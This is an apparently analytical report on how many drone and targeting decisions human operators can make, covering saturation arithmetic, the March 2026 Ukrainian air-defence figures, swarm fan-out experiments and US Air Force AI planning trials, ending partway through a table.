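Suppose 30 drones arrive over two minutes and each needs a 20-second decision. One operator can make six decisions in two minutes, so the defence needs five operators. A single operator would still have 24 drones waiting at the end and would need another eight minutes to work through them.

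Five operators are the right number only if the drones arrive evenly, one every four seconds. If all 30 appear together and the defenders have one minute to decide, each operator can deal with three drones, so the defence needs ten operators. With four operators and even arrivals, a queue builds up, but the last drone waits only about 30 seconds. Four are therefore enough if the radar detects the drones far enough away to allow for that delay. An attacker can overload the operators more easily by bunching the drones and hiding them for as long as possible.

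Software that cut each decision from 20 seconds to four would let one operator handle the whole attack. The operator could also handle it by deciding on five drones at a time, if they were flying together and clearly belonged to the same raid. In both cases a person would still authorise force against every drone, but with less time or attention for each.

The value of speed follows a different pattern here than in the oscillator model. While a defence is saturated, every second saved lets it deal with more drones. Once the operators can keep up, saving more time gains nothing unless they use it for a second shot or a more careful look.

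### Interceptors can run out first

Deciding to shoot is of little use without something to shoot with. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, offered a simple equation for missile fights between warships. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, intended it for exploratory analysis, since nobody can know in advance how and where ships will fight. In its basic form it is:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable one ship

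The answer cannot be below zero or above the number of ships present. The number of missiles stopped equals the number of defending ships multiplied by the number each can stop in one salvo. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains that jamming and decoys count towards this defensive power, as do interceptors.

Suppose three ships can each stop eight missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 24 disables none of them, but a salvo of 30, which is 25% larger, puts six missiles through the defences and disables all three. Lanchester's equations have no such sudden jump, because losses build up continuously. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) states as a law of salvo warfare that the two sides exchange pulses of combat power. Ahern and colleagues set Hughes's salvo model aside because it lacks continuous battle dynamics, but pulses describe a drone raid more naturally.

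The same subtraction works for the 30 drones. The number the defence can stop is limited by both the decisions it has time to make and its supply of working interceptors. If five operators make all 30 decisions but the depot has ten interceptors, the defence can shoot down at most ten drones, and at least 20 get through. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, the defence would shoot down eight on average. Two operators could have made enough decisions to use all ten interceptors, so the other three would help only by picking out decoys.

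Hughes's equation combines all this in a single figure for defensive power, although fuller versions add factors between 0 and 1 for scouting and readiness. To judge whether people are the limit, it is better to keep the parts separate. A defence that runs out of interceptors and one that runs out of time to decide may let through the same number of drones, but faster software would help only the second.

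### The attack of 24 March 2026

On 24 March 2026, Russia launched what was then the largest drone attack of its war on Ukraine. Ukraine has since launched larger ones. Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) reports that a June attack set a record for both countries, and AsiaOne's *Russia says its air defences intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives a figure of 1,336 intercepted in November. But the Russian defence ministry publishes only the number of drones it intercepts, so its figures don't show what share got through. The March attack is more useful because Ukraine published the numbers of both launches and interceptions.

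According to the air force figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026), Russia launched 392 drones overnight and another 556 between 09:00 and 18:00. Ukraine brought down or otherwise neutralised 365 of the first group and 541 of the second, leaving 42 of the 948, or about 4%. It also stopped 25 of the 34 missiles in the overnight attack, so about a quarter got through.

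These are one side's wartime counts. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Largest aerial attack recorded in a single day* gives a total of 999 drones, including Gerberas, a cheap type that Russia often uses as a decoy. Shooting down a decoy raises the defender's success rate even though the decoy would have done little damage.

The share getting through fell from about 7% at night to under 3% during the larger daytime attack. If time to decide had been the national limit, that share should have risen with the number of drones. The comparison is rough, because daylight probably helped the defenders and the night attack also included the missiles. But the defenders also had enough time on average. At 20 seconds each, 556 decisions add up to about three hours of work, which one operator for the whole country could have done during the nine-hour daytime attack.

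National averages and totals do not show how many drones a single crew faces at once. The ministry counted about 250 drones in the Kyiv region alone. Even if all of them had arrived within an hour, two people could have made the 250 decisions at 20 seconds each, provided the drones were evenly spaced. But a tight group of 30 could still have overwhelmed one crew.

Flying the interceptor takes much longer than deciding to launch it. Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones are flown by hand, according to an investor quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank. If each interception occupies a crew for ten minutes, the same 250 drones in an hour would require 42 crews, compared with two people to make the launch decisions.

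Ukrainian reports identify the same shortage. 112.ua's *Ukraine's Drone Dilemma* reports deliveries of more than 1,500 interceptors a day for use against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses most, and names trained crews as the main bottleneck. President Volodymyr Zelensky made the same point in razomua.media's *Production of up to 1,000 interceptors a day*, as did a Ukrainian air defence colonel in Particle.news' *Interceptor Drones Now Down One in Three Russian Aerial Threats, Ukraine Says*. Ukraine's defence minister told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 drones of all types in March, or more than 1,000 a day on average. Cheap interceptors were evidently not scarce overall, although a particular crew could still run out.

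For missiles, the supply of interceptors matters much more. The United States makes about 600 Patriot interceptors a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Defense expert*, which is fewer than two a day to share among all the countries that want them. Three weeks after the March attack, Ukrainian officials acknowledged in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine scrambles to supply air defenses as large-scale Russia attacks kill 16* (2026) that stocks of advanced interceptors were running low. The nine missiles that got through in March don't prove that a battery had run out, because some may have been too fast or too well aimed to stop.

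Russia's timing also fits an attempt to wear down crews and stocks better than an attempt to overload people's decisions. Euromaidan Press' *Largest strike of war* (2026) describes an attack that began in the evening and drained the defences for hours. Spreading drones over a day lowers the number that any operator faces at once, but it keeps crews awake and uses up ammunition. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, a think-tank study of an earlier phase of the campaign, found that Russia took the same approach then, accepting the loss of more than 75% of its drones to try to overwhelm the defences gradually.

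There is some evidence of delay at the decision step. An interview covered in Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* (2026) mentions ground crews who sometimes did not get clearance to shoot at Shaheds. A cautious commander could cause that as easily as an overloaded one. Weather can stop an interception before a commander has to decide. In Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*, a Ukrainian known as Ramzes explains that crews usually need to see their target, and that almost all Shaheds can get through when they fly in cloud.

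So the March attack probably did not reach the limit on human decisions in the country as a whole. The more likely limits were a shortage of trained crews against drones and a shortage of interceptors against missiles. The crew shortage is also a human limit, but it is a shortage of people to steer interceptors. Software that guides the interceptor to its target would ease that shortage, and a person could still approve each attack.

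### One decision for many drones

Defensive swarms are meant to deal with a whole attack at once. In September 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) described a demonstration of one such system, CARI, at a US Army exercise. A radar detected a hostile swarm, and CARI released defensive drones from a truck without waiting for a person. The drones formed a three-dimensional "wall" in the attackers' path and rearranged themselves when the attackers moved or split up. One operator managed the whole swarm, and the wall held when two drones temporarily lost their connection.

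The operator still took part in the use of force, because the defensive drones could home in on individual attackers only after the operator switched them to a terminal-guidance mode. If that switch takes 20 seconds and covers 30 attackers, one person can do the work that required five in the earlier calculation. The switch counts as authorising force against a particular group only if the operator has looked at that group first.

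Lockheed Martin's account does not give the number of attacking drones, and it reports a lock on a target but no completed interception. The demonstration shows that one person can direct a defensive swarm under test conditions, but not how many attackers the swarm would stop. The system also appears to use up one drone for each attacker it hits. If so, 30 attackers would still exhaust a swarm of ten.

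Another Lockheed Martin product, the Morfius X-Rotor, addresses the shortage of interceptors. Simkins (2026), in *Lockheed Martin’s Morfius X-Rotor built to fry 50 enemy drones*, reports the company's claim that this recoverable drone can knock out 50 others in a single flight. If it works as advertised, a depot with one of them could stop all 30 attackers. Human approval would then be the limit again, because an operator who approved each target separately would still get through only six in two minutes.

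### What both models leave out

The oscillator model represents when an agent decides but not what it decides, so an agent that is ahead gets the full benefit even if it has decided to attack its own side. The saturation calculation treats every 20-second decision as correct. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022) do note in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* that misjudging a threat makes the decision wrong, but when they simulate a tank battle, they represent judgment and decision by the time each takes.

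If operators can make mistakes, deciding faster about the 30 drones is not always better. Suppose an operator who takes 20 seconds per decision is right 95% of the time, and one who takes five seconds is right 80% of the time. In two minutes, the slow operator makes six decisions, almost all correct, while the fast one makes 24, of which about 19 are correct and five are wrong. The fast operator is much better if a mistake only wastes a cheap interceptor. But if a mistake could mean shooting down an airliner, five mistakes may be worse than leaving most of the drones alone.

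The equations don't allow for deception either. Each oscillator responds to its opponent's true phase, as if each headquarters could see exactly how far the other had got with its decisions. Neither side can pretend to be slow, or prepare one attack while showing another. The saturation calculation does include decoys, because a decoy takes up an operator's 20 seconds like any other object, but it can't represent a defender who misunderstands the whole attack. Both models therefore leave out most of what Boyd meant by orientation.

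Both models also treat the contest as the same from one raid to the next. Natural frequencies and decision times are fixed, and coupling can change with losses but not with learning. In Ukraine both sides keep changing these quantities. Ukrainian forces formed mobile fire groups in 2022, added jamming, and later turned to interceptor drones, but the Modern War Institute at West Point observes that each advantage over Shahed-type drones has been short-lived. A crew that needs 20 seconds to recognise the current drone may need a minute after Russia changes its shape or speed, which would raise the number of operators in the calculation from five to 15.

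## How many machines one person can direct

Most of Ukraine's interceptor drones need a pilot for the whole flight, so putting twice as many in the air takes twice as many pilots. Armed forces hope swarm software will let one person direct several at once. The usual measure of this is fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct at a required level of performance. Published figures range from one to well over a hundred, largely because participants in the experiments did very different jobs.

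### How software reduces the number of orders

If every machine needs its own instructions, ten machines take ten times the effort of one. If the machines must cooperate closely, the effort can grow faster than their number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pushing a box with two robots, one at each corner, where the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Swarm software is meant to make one order take the same effort however many machines carry it out.

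One way to let a person direct many machines is to give each machine a few rules about its neighbours. In the "boids" algorithm, which the programmer Craig Reynolds published in 1987 to animate flocks of birds, each member steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and heading of those nearby, and moves towards the middle of the group. An operator can then send 20 drones to a bridge by giving one destination. The drones keep their spacing on the way, and if one fails, the others close the gap without an order.

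These rules don't settle which drone should attack which target. Drones can divide up the targets by holding an auction over their radio links. Suppose an operator has approved three targets and three drones are available. Each drone works out its flight time to each target, in seconds:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Drone B | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| Drone C | 40 | 45 | 35 |

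In the simplest auction, the drone with the shortest flight to a target wins each round. Drone A takes target 1 with a 20-second flight, then drone C takes target 3 with a 35-second flight. That leaves drone B with target 2, which is 60 seconds away.

In a better auction, each drone bids for its nearest target based on how much time it would lose by taking its second choice. Drone A would lose 10 seconds by giving up target 1 and drone B would lose 35, so B outbids A. Drone C bids 5 for target 3, unopposed. In the next round, target 1 requires too high a bid for A, so A takes target 2. The last drone arrives after 35 seconds instead of 60, and the total flight time falls from 115 seconds to 90.

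A person could find that answer on paper, because three drones can be paired with three targets in only six ways, but ten drones and ten targets can be paired in more than 3.6 million. The auction saves the operator that work, but the bids contain only flight times. The operator had to determine whether target 2 was a tank or a tractor before the auction began.

A central program can also assign the work to vehicles. In the system described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a program called the dispatcher picks vehicles that have the right equipment and are close to the job. The commander gives orders as plays ("tactics" in the paper). For example, a commander can point at a building on a virtual map and choose "Surveil". The dispatcher then sends drones with forward-facing cameras to look at the walls and one with a downward-facing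 camera to look at the roof. The drones plan their own routes, and a fresh drone can replace one whose battery runs low.

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who led the study, compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. A play can replace dozens of separate flight paths if the software can carry it out with little help.

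### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. The standard formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds on its own and then needs 15 seconds of its operator's attention to be assigned a new area. While it searches, the operator can attend to eight other drones for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out is nine drones. Doubling the 120-second neglect time or halving the 15-second interaction time would raise it to 17.

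If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 135, one operator can direct at most nine, and nine would leave the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several experiments in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Six drones would keep the operator busy for 67% of the time and a seventh would raise that to 78%, so a planner who followed the 70% rule would stop at six.

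The formula also assumes that the drones need help one after another. In practice two may need it at once, and the second has to wait. A drone can also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who hasn't noticed that a drone is circling an empty field may leave it there for minutes. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

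fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 10 seconds in the queue and another 15 because the operator has not noticed it, the fan-out falls from nine to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. One operator supervised four drones that flew themselves along planned routes. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and in some cases armed and fired the weapons. Including the waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because drones waited while operators had not noticed that they needed attention.

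The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version, where software largely ran the mission and the operator handled exceptions. Automation can shorten the queue by making fewer demands on people, but they may still miss the demands that remain. Boredom can also reduce situation awareness, so an operator with little to do may respond late. The percentages are changes in a calculated limit, because the operators always had four drones and nobody tested whether they could handle more.

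Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found another reason the formula's numbers are too high. They first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it kept making progress. Operators left the robots alone for much less time than that. The operators saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they gave the robots short tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. A more capable robot therefore raises fan-out only to the extent that its operator is willing to leave it alone for longer.

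Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do next and entering the command. Choosing and recalling probably take longer as the group grows, although the formula treats interaction time as fixed. In their experience, entering the command took only a minor part of the time. Making commands easier to enter may therefore raise fan-out less than designers hope.

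### From eight robots to 130

Olsen and Wood expected a group's output to rise with the number of robots until the operator had no attention to spare, and then level off. In their tests with simulated search robots, output leveled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014).

Becker and colleagues had players of an online game steer between one and 500 simulated robots to push a block through an S-shaped maze. Players finished fastest with about 130. This is weak evidence about the limits of attention, because every robot received the same command, so steering 500 took no more commands than steering one. The researchers kept the swarm's total pushing force constant, and suggest that the best number may have depended on the sizes of the robots, the obstacles and the block.

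In another version of the game, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot. Some early testers found it overwhelming to follow 100 robots at once. Hiding the individual machines can help a person move a swarm, but it would work poorly when the person needs to check what each machine has found.

Military tasks usually require more decisions per machine. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost situation awareness. The missiles flew themselves, so the difficult part was choosing which one to redirect. Participants did not have to identify the targets.

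An older US government review, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, put the limit at 16 craft when a person only chooses destinations, seven for moderately complex piloting or missions, and four for complex craft of different types. It also found no evidence that anyone could keep a complete mental picture of more than about 16 objects. Larger swarms don't disprove this, because their commanders may work without a complete picture.

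In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how well pilots kept track of their drones as the fleet grew. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked, for example, how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute.

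| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives about 198, 382 and 482 inspection points. The larger fleets inspected more points, but their pilots knew less about the drones. Fifteen drones would be the best choice for coverage alone, but five would be best if the pilot needs to know which drones are in trouble. With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded.

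Six pilots are too few to give precise numbers. Output per drone may also have dropped with 15 drones because the site had only 532 inspection points and the largest fleet was running out of points to inspect.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence about a real swarm comes from an exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The exercise concluded OFFSET, a research programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams and colleagues recorded data during 12 shifts in which one of two commanders directed small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated. In most shifts the robots searched a mock town for information, located an important target and tried to secure it. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset inside a building and could not see the swarm directly.

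Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task uses. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders reached that level in eight of the 12 shifts, but in only 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%). The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

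Some periods were much more intense than the average. On 16 November the team gave a demonstration for important visitors and tried to get every available vehicle moving at once. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates indicated overload, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift. Launching so many vehicles together caused many of them to block one another. Commanders normally let the vehicles resolve such jams themselves, but with the visitors watching, the commander stepped in early and wrote new orders.

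Commanders also found it hard work to pick vehicles by hand. In one early shift with both real and simulated drones, the dispatcher assigned real ones to jobs meant only for simulated ones. Because people were standing near the launch area and a mistake could have hurt someone, the commander had to go through the drones one by one. One commander explained that when they could not rely on automatic assignment, they could not pay attention to anything else.

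The longest overload came on 17 November, when the commander was trying to give orders to only 30 simulated vehicles while the radio network kept failing. During another fault, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

This pattern fits the fan-out formula. A fault shortens neglect time for many vehicles at once, and choosing vehicles by hand lengthens interaction time. A commander may easily handle 100 robots when everything works but struggle with 30 when something fails. An enemy that jams the radio links would be trying to cause this kind of trouble.

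The claim that one person directed a hundred robots also needs some qualification. During the 16 November shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over two hours. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries and watched for accidents, and another team member told the commander which plans and plays to issue. Two commanders worked together on the shift with the most real vehicles, 140.

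The workload figures are also uncertain, and the 3.1% could be too high or too low. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which was probably one of the largest demands. They used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone instead. But the commanders often rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did, and stress seems to have raised the algorithm's estimates of physical effort.

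A second team, from the American defence company Northrop Grumman, took a different system to the same exercise. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Together, the two demonstrations are strong evidence that one trained person with a support crew can command the movements of a very large group.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat will lose machines and receive replacements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of coloured drones flocking across a screen. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

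Sixteen participants watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones that either stayed the same size or changed by two drones from one clip to the next. When the swarm shrank, the workload tended to stay higher than it was for people already watching a swarm of the smaller size. When the swarm grew, participants tended to find it no harder, and sometimes easier, than a steady swarm of the new size. An operator who has just lost two of 14 drones may therefore feel more strain than one who had 12 all along.

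The other 18 participants watched 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by 4 to 16 at a time. The effects on workload weakened or disappeared when the change was large. Hunt and colleagues suspect that people start afresh after a large change. But accuracy fell after increases of eight or more drones and improved after decreases of that size. The researchers suggest adding drones gradually, and using a large change when a designer wants to clear the strain left over from a bigger swarm. Gradual additions do seem safer, given the drop in accuracy after large increases.

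The effects were modest, and the test covered only watching the swarm. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can usually report a missing drone by itself. Operators would spend more of their time giving the swarm new tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems, and that work might produce a different pattern.

### Ratios in service

Forces in the field have mostly not reached the number of machines per person seen in experiments. In January 2026, American forces ordinarily used at least one trained operator for each drone, who directed it constantly during all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). With maintenance included, even a small drone can have a crew of six.

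Ukrainian forces have reduced the work of flying drones before the work of choosing targets. The drones in the Pasika system fly themselves, but an operator still chooses the targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that units using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer typically sent out three drones with a crew of three, or one person per drone, where the same attack would otherwise have taken nine people.

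An American test on 8 January 2026 had a better ratio. A single operator directed one lead drone and three attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to develop drone swarms that find and destroy targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*.

Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what needed to be hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that the operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The ratio is one person to four drones in both accounts, but the person's job differs. Auterion's account puts a human in the loop, while the narrator's, taken literally, leaves the choice of targets to the drone.

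Five days later the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of machines. In the same announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

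Plain language would make such a system easier to learn, and a soldier who can talk to a swarm keeps both hands free. But it might raise fan-out less than these advantages suggest, if Olsen and Wood are right that entering commands is a minor part of the work. An operator would still have to notice that something was wrong, recall what the machines were doing and decide how to respond. An orchestrator could reduce that work too, but only by adapting the plan on its own when circumstances change. The contest rules call for this ability and require the software to work when the connection is intermittent. They also include an instruction to show operators accurately how good the connection is, so that nobody wrongly assumes they are in control.

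One of the sample orders in the rules tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A commander can say that in a few seconds, but someone or something then has to recognise a threat. If the vehicles report each approaching object and wait for an answer, the commander doesn't have to steer them but still has to identify every object. If they decide for themselves, the commander has delegated that judgement to them. The contest postponed such questions. DroneDJ (2026) described five phases that began with code alone and introduced "target-related awareness and sharing" only later.

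### Moving a swarm and judging its targets

Few of these experiments asked people to judge whether an object was a legitimate target. Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators targets in advance. The Fort Campbell robots recognised printed tags, and the software used a lookup table to identify each tag as an enemy, a civilian or a bomb. This let the researchers concentrate on making the swarm larger. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with real image recognition would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises they had tried live video from the vehicles, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connections unreliable.

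The number of machines a person can move depends on how long the machines can work unattended, how often several need help at once, and how reliable the radio links are. With good plays and automatic assignment, one person can move hundreds. When a person has to judge every target, the limit depends on how often the machines find a possible target and how long each judgement takes, so a fan-out of 100 for movement doesn't apply to the use of force.

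Suppose each drone in a swarm finds a possible target every ten minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge it. One operator can then keep up with 30 drones by working without a break, or 21 under the 70% rule. A swarm of 100 would need five operators under that rule, even if a single order could send out all 100. If each judgement takes two minutes, an operator working without a break can keep up with only five drones.

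Better autonomy can reduce the number of machines one person can direct. A drone that searches twice as fast without help needs less steering, but it may also find possible targets twice as often, so the same operator can support only half as many drones. Software could reduce the load by filtering out objects that are clearly not targets. The operator would see fewer false alarms but couldn't correct the filter when it discarded a real target.

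## AI planning aids and the human step that remains

Before a swarm or a flight of bombers launches, a staff has to choose the target, weapons and route. Software can do much of that work and leave the final choice to a person. How much this speeds up the whole decision depends largely on how long the person takes.

The most detailed public evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each of the three experiments in 2025 dealt with one. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft in a fight, first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools. Developers watched them, wrote software to help, and tested it in similar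 battles over two weeks.

### The experiments of 2025

DASH 1, in April, focused on identifying which actions towards an object were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell sevenfold when people worked with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate.

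The sevenfold figure is useful because it includes the time people took. But the battle managers did the unaided run first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the second battle was similar but not identical, so it may also have been easier. Having half the crews start with the software would have helped separate these effects.

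DASH 2, held in July, was about choosing the best weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

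To spot that mistake, a person has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there. The simulation included Army, Navy, space and cyber capabilities, and one battle manager told DefenseScoop he did not have the training to make full use of them. He also valued the software for suggesting options he would not have thought of, but those are probably the ones he would find hardest to check.

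Claude's times for DASH 2 imply that the software was 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, put the figure at 16. The two probably measured different things. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as equal to people in accuracy. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case, but this is a forecast, not a test result.

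DASH 3, in September, focused on generating courses of action, which are tactical plans specifying which forces do what, and in what order, to reach an objective. Six companies and one military team built the tools. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

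### What the 97% and 48% measure

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the people as a group. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best human crew, so the gap between typical software and typical people could be much smaller. Henley also does not give the scoring criteria, the number of plans or a description of the judges. A plan with a small timing error may have counted as just as invalid as one that would lose an aircraft.

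Another weakness of the test was that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The commander of the host squadron traced some inaccurate decisions by earlier tools to the Air Force's failure to supply weather data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The 97% is therefore little evidence of how well the best tool would handle weather.

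The human planners' 48% probably understates how well a staff would do on familiar work. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put operators under stress and outside their normal training. The operators had about 20 pages of material to learn beforehand, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Meanwhile, the developers of the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form it could use.

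A defender of the experiment could fairly reply that war also gives tired people unfamiliar problems, and that software that retains every detail it is given is especially useful then. But somebody still has to prepare the data. Ohlund added that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

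An earlier step is mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. It used ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and graded the answers against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, answers met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright but only 33% of those that the model had to infer.

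The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so the test doesn't show that people do better. A planning team would have needed a week or more for each answer. But about six in ten of the models' failures were omissions, which take longer to find than false statements. A person can check a fuel figure against a table, but has to understand the situation to notice that a plan leaves out an ally's objections.

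### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the steps from all three earlier experiments in one exercise, MASH. Software from different developers recommended actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out and added the support they would need. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), recalled that one assignment had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six.

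That is one participant's recollection, and the team had already practiced for a week. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported in July that analysis of the data was still under way. But for a complete job that includes people, a gain of five or six times is more believable than the 120 times from DASH 2.

The next round took place in July. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, but gives no speed or validity figures for the round. A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules on when it could use force changed during the exercise. Ohlund promised a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but harder to score. When four trained planners graded the same answers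 for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, they agreed only moderately.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a headquarters takes 16 minutes to write a plan, three to check it and five to issue the orders, for a total of 24 minutes. The 16 minutes comes from DASH 2, and the checking and issuing times are illustrative. If software writes the plan in eight seconds, planning is 120 times faster, but the whole cycle still takes eight minutes and eight seconds, which is only about three times faster.

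Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the accelerated step took, and s is how many times faster that step is now. In the example, f is two-thirds and s is 120, which gives an overall speedup of 2.95. Even instant planning would give only 3, because checking and orders would still take eight minutes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example with a smaller gain. If generating a design takes a fifth of the total time, making that step 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

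The gain disappears if the headquarters checks all ten plans the software produces. At three minutes each, the checks take half an hour and lengthen the cycle to just over 35 minutes. That is longer than the original cycle, which would have taken only 30 minutes even if the staff had checked three plans of its own. If the staff originally checked one plan, a person can check up to six machine plans and still finish sooner than before.

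| Arrangement | Planning | Checking | Orders | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff writes one plan | 16:00 | 3:00 | 5:00 | 24:00 |
| Software plans, one person checks one plan | 0:08 | 3:00 | 5:00 | 8:08 |
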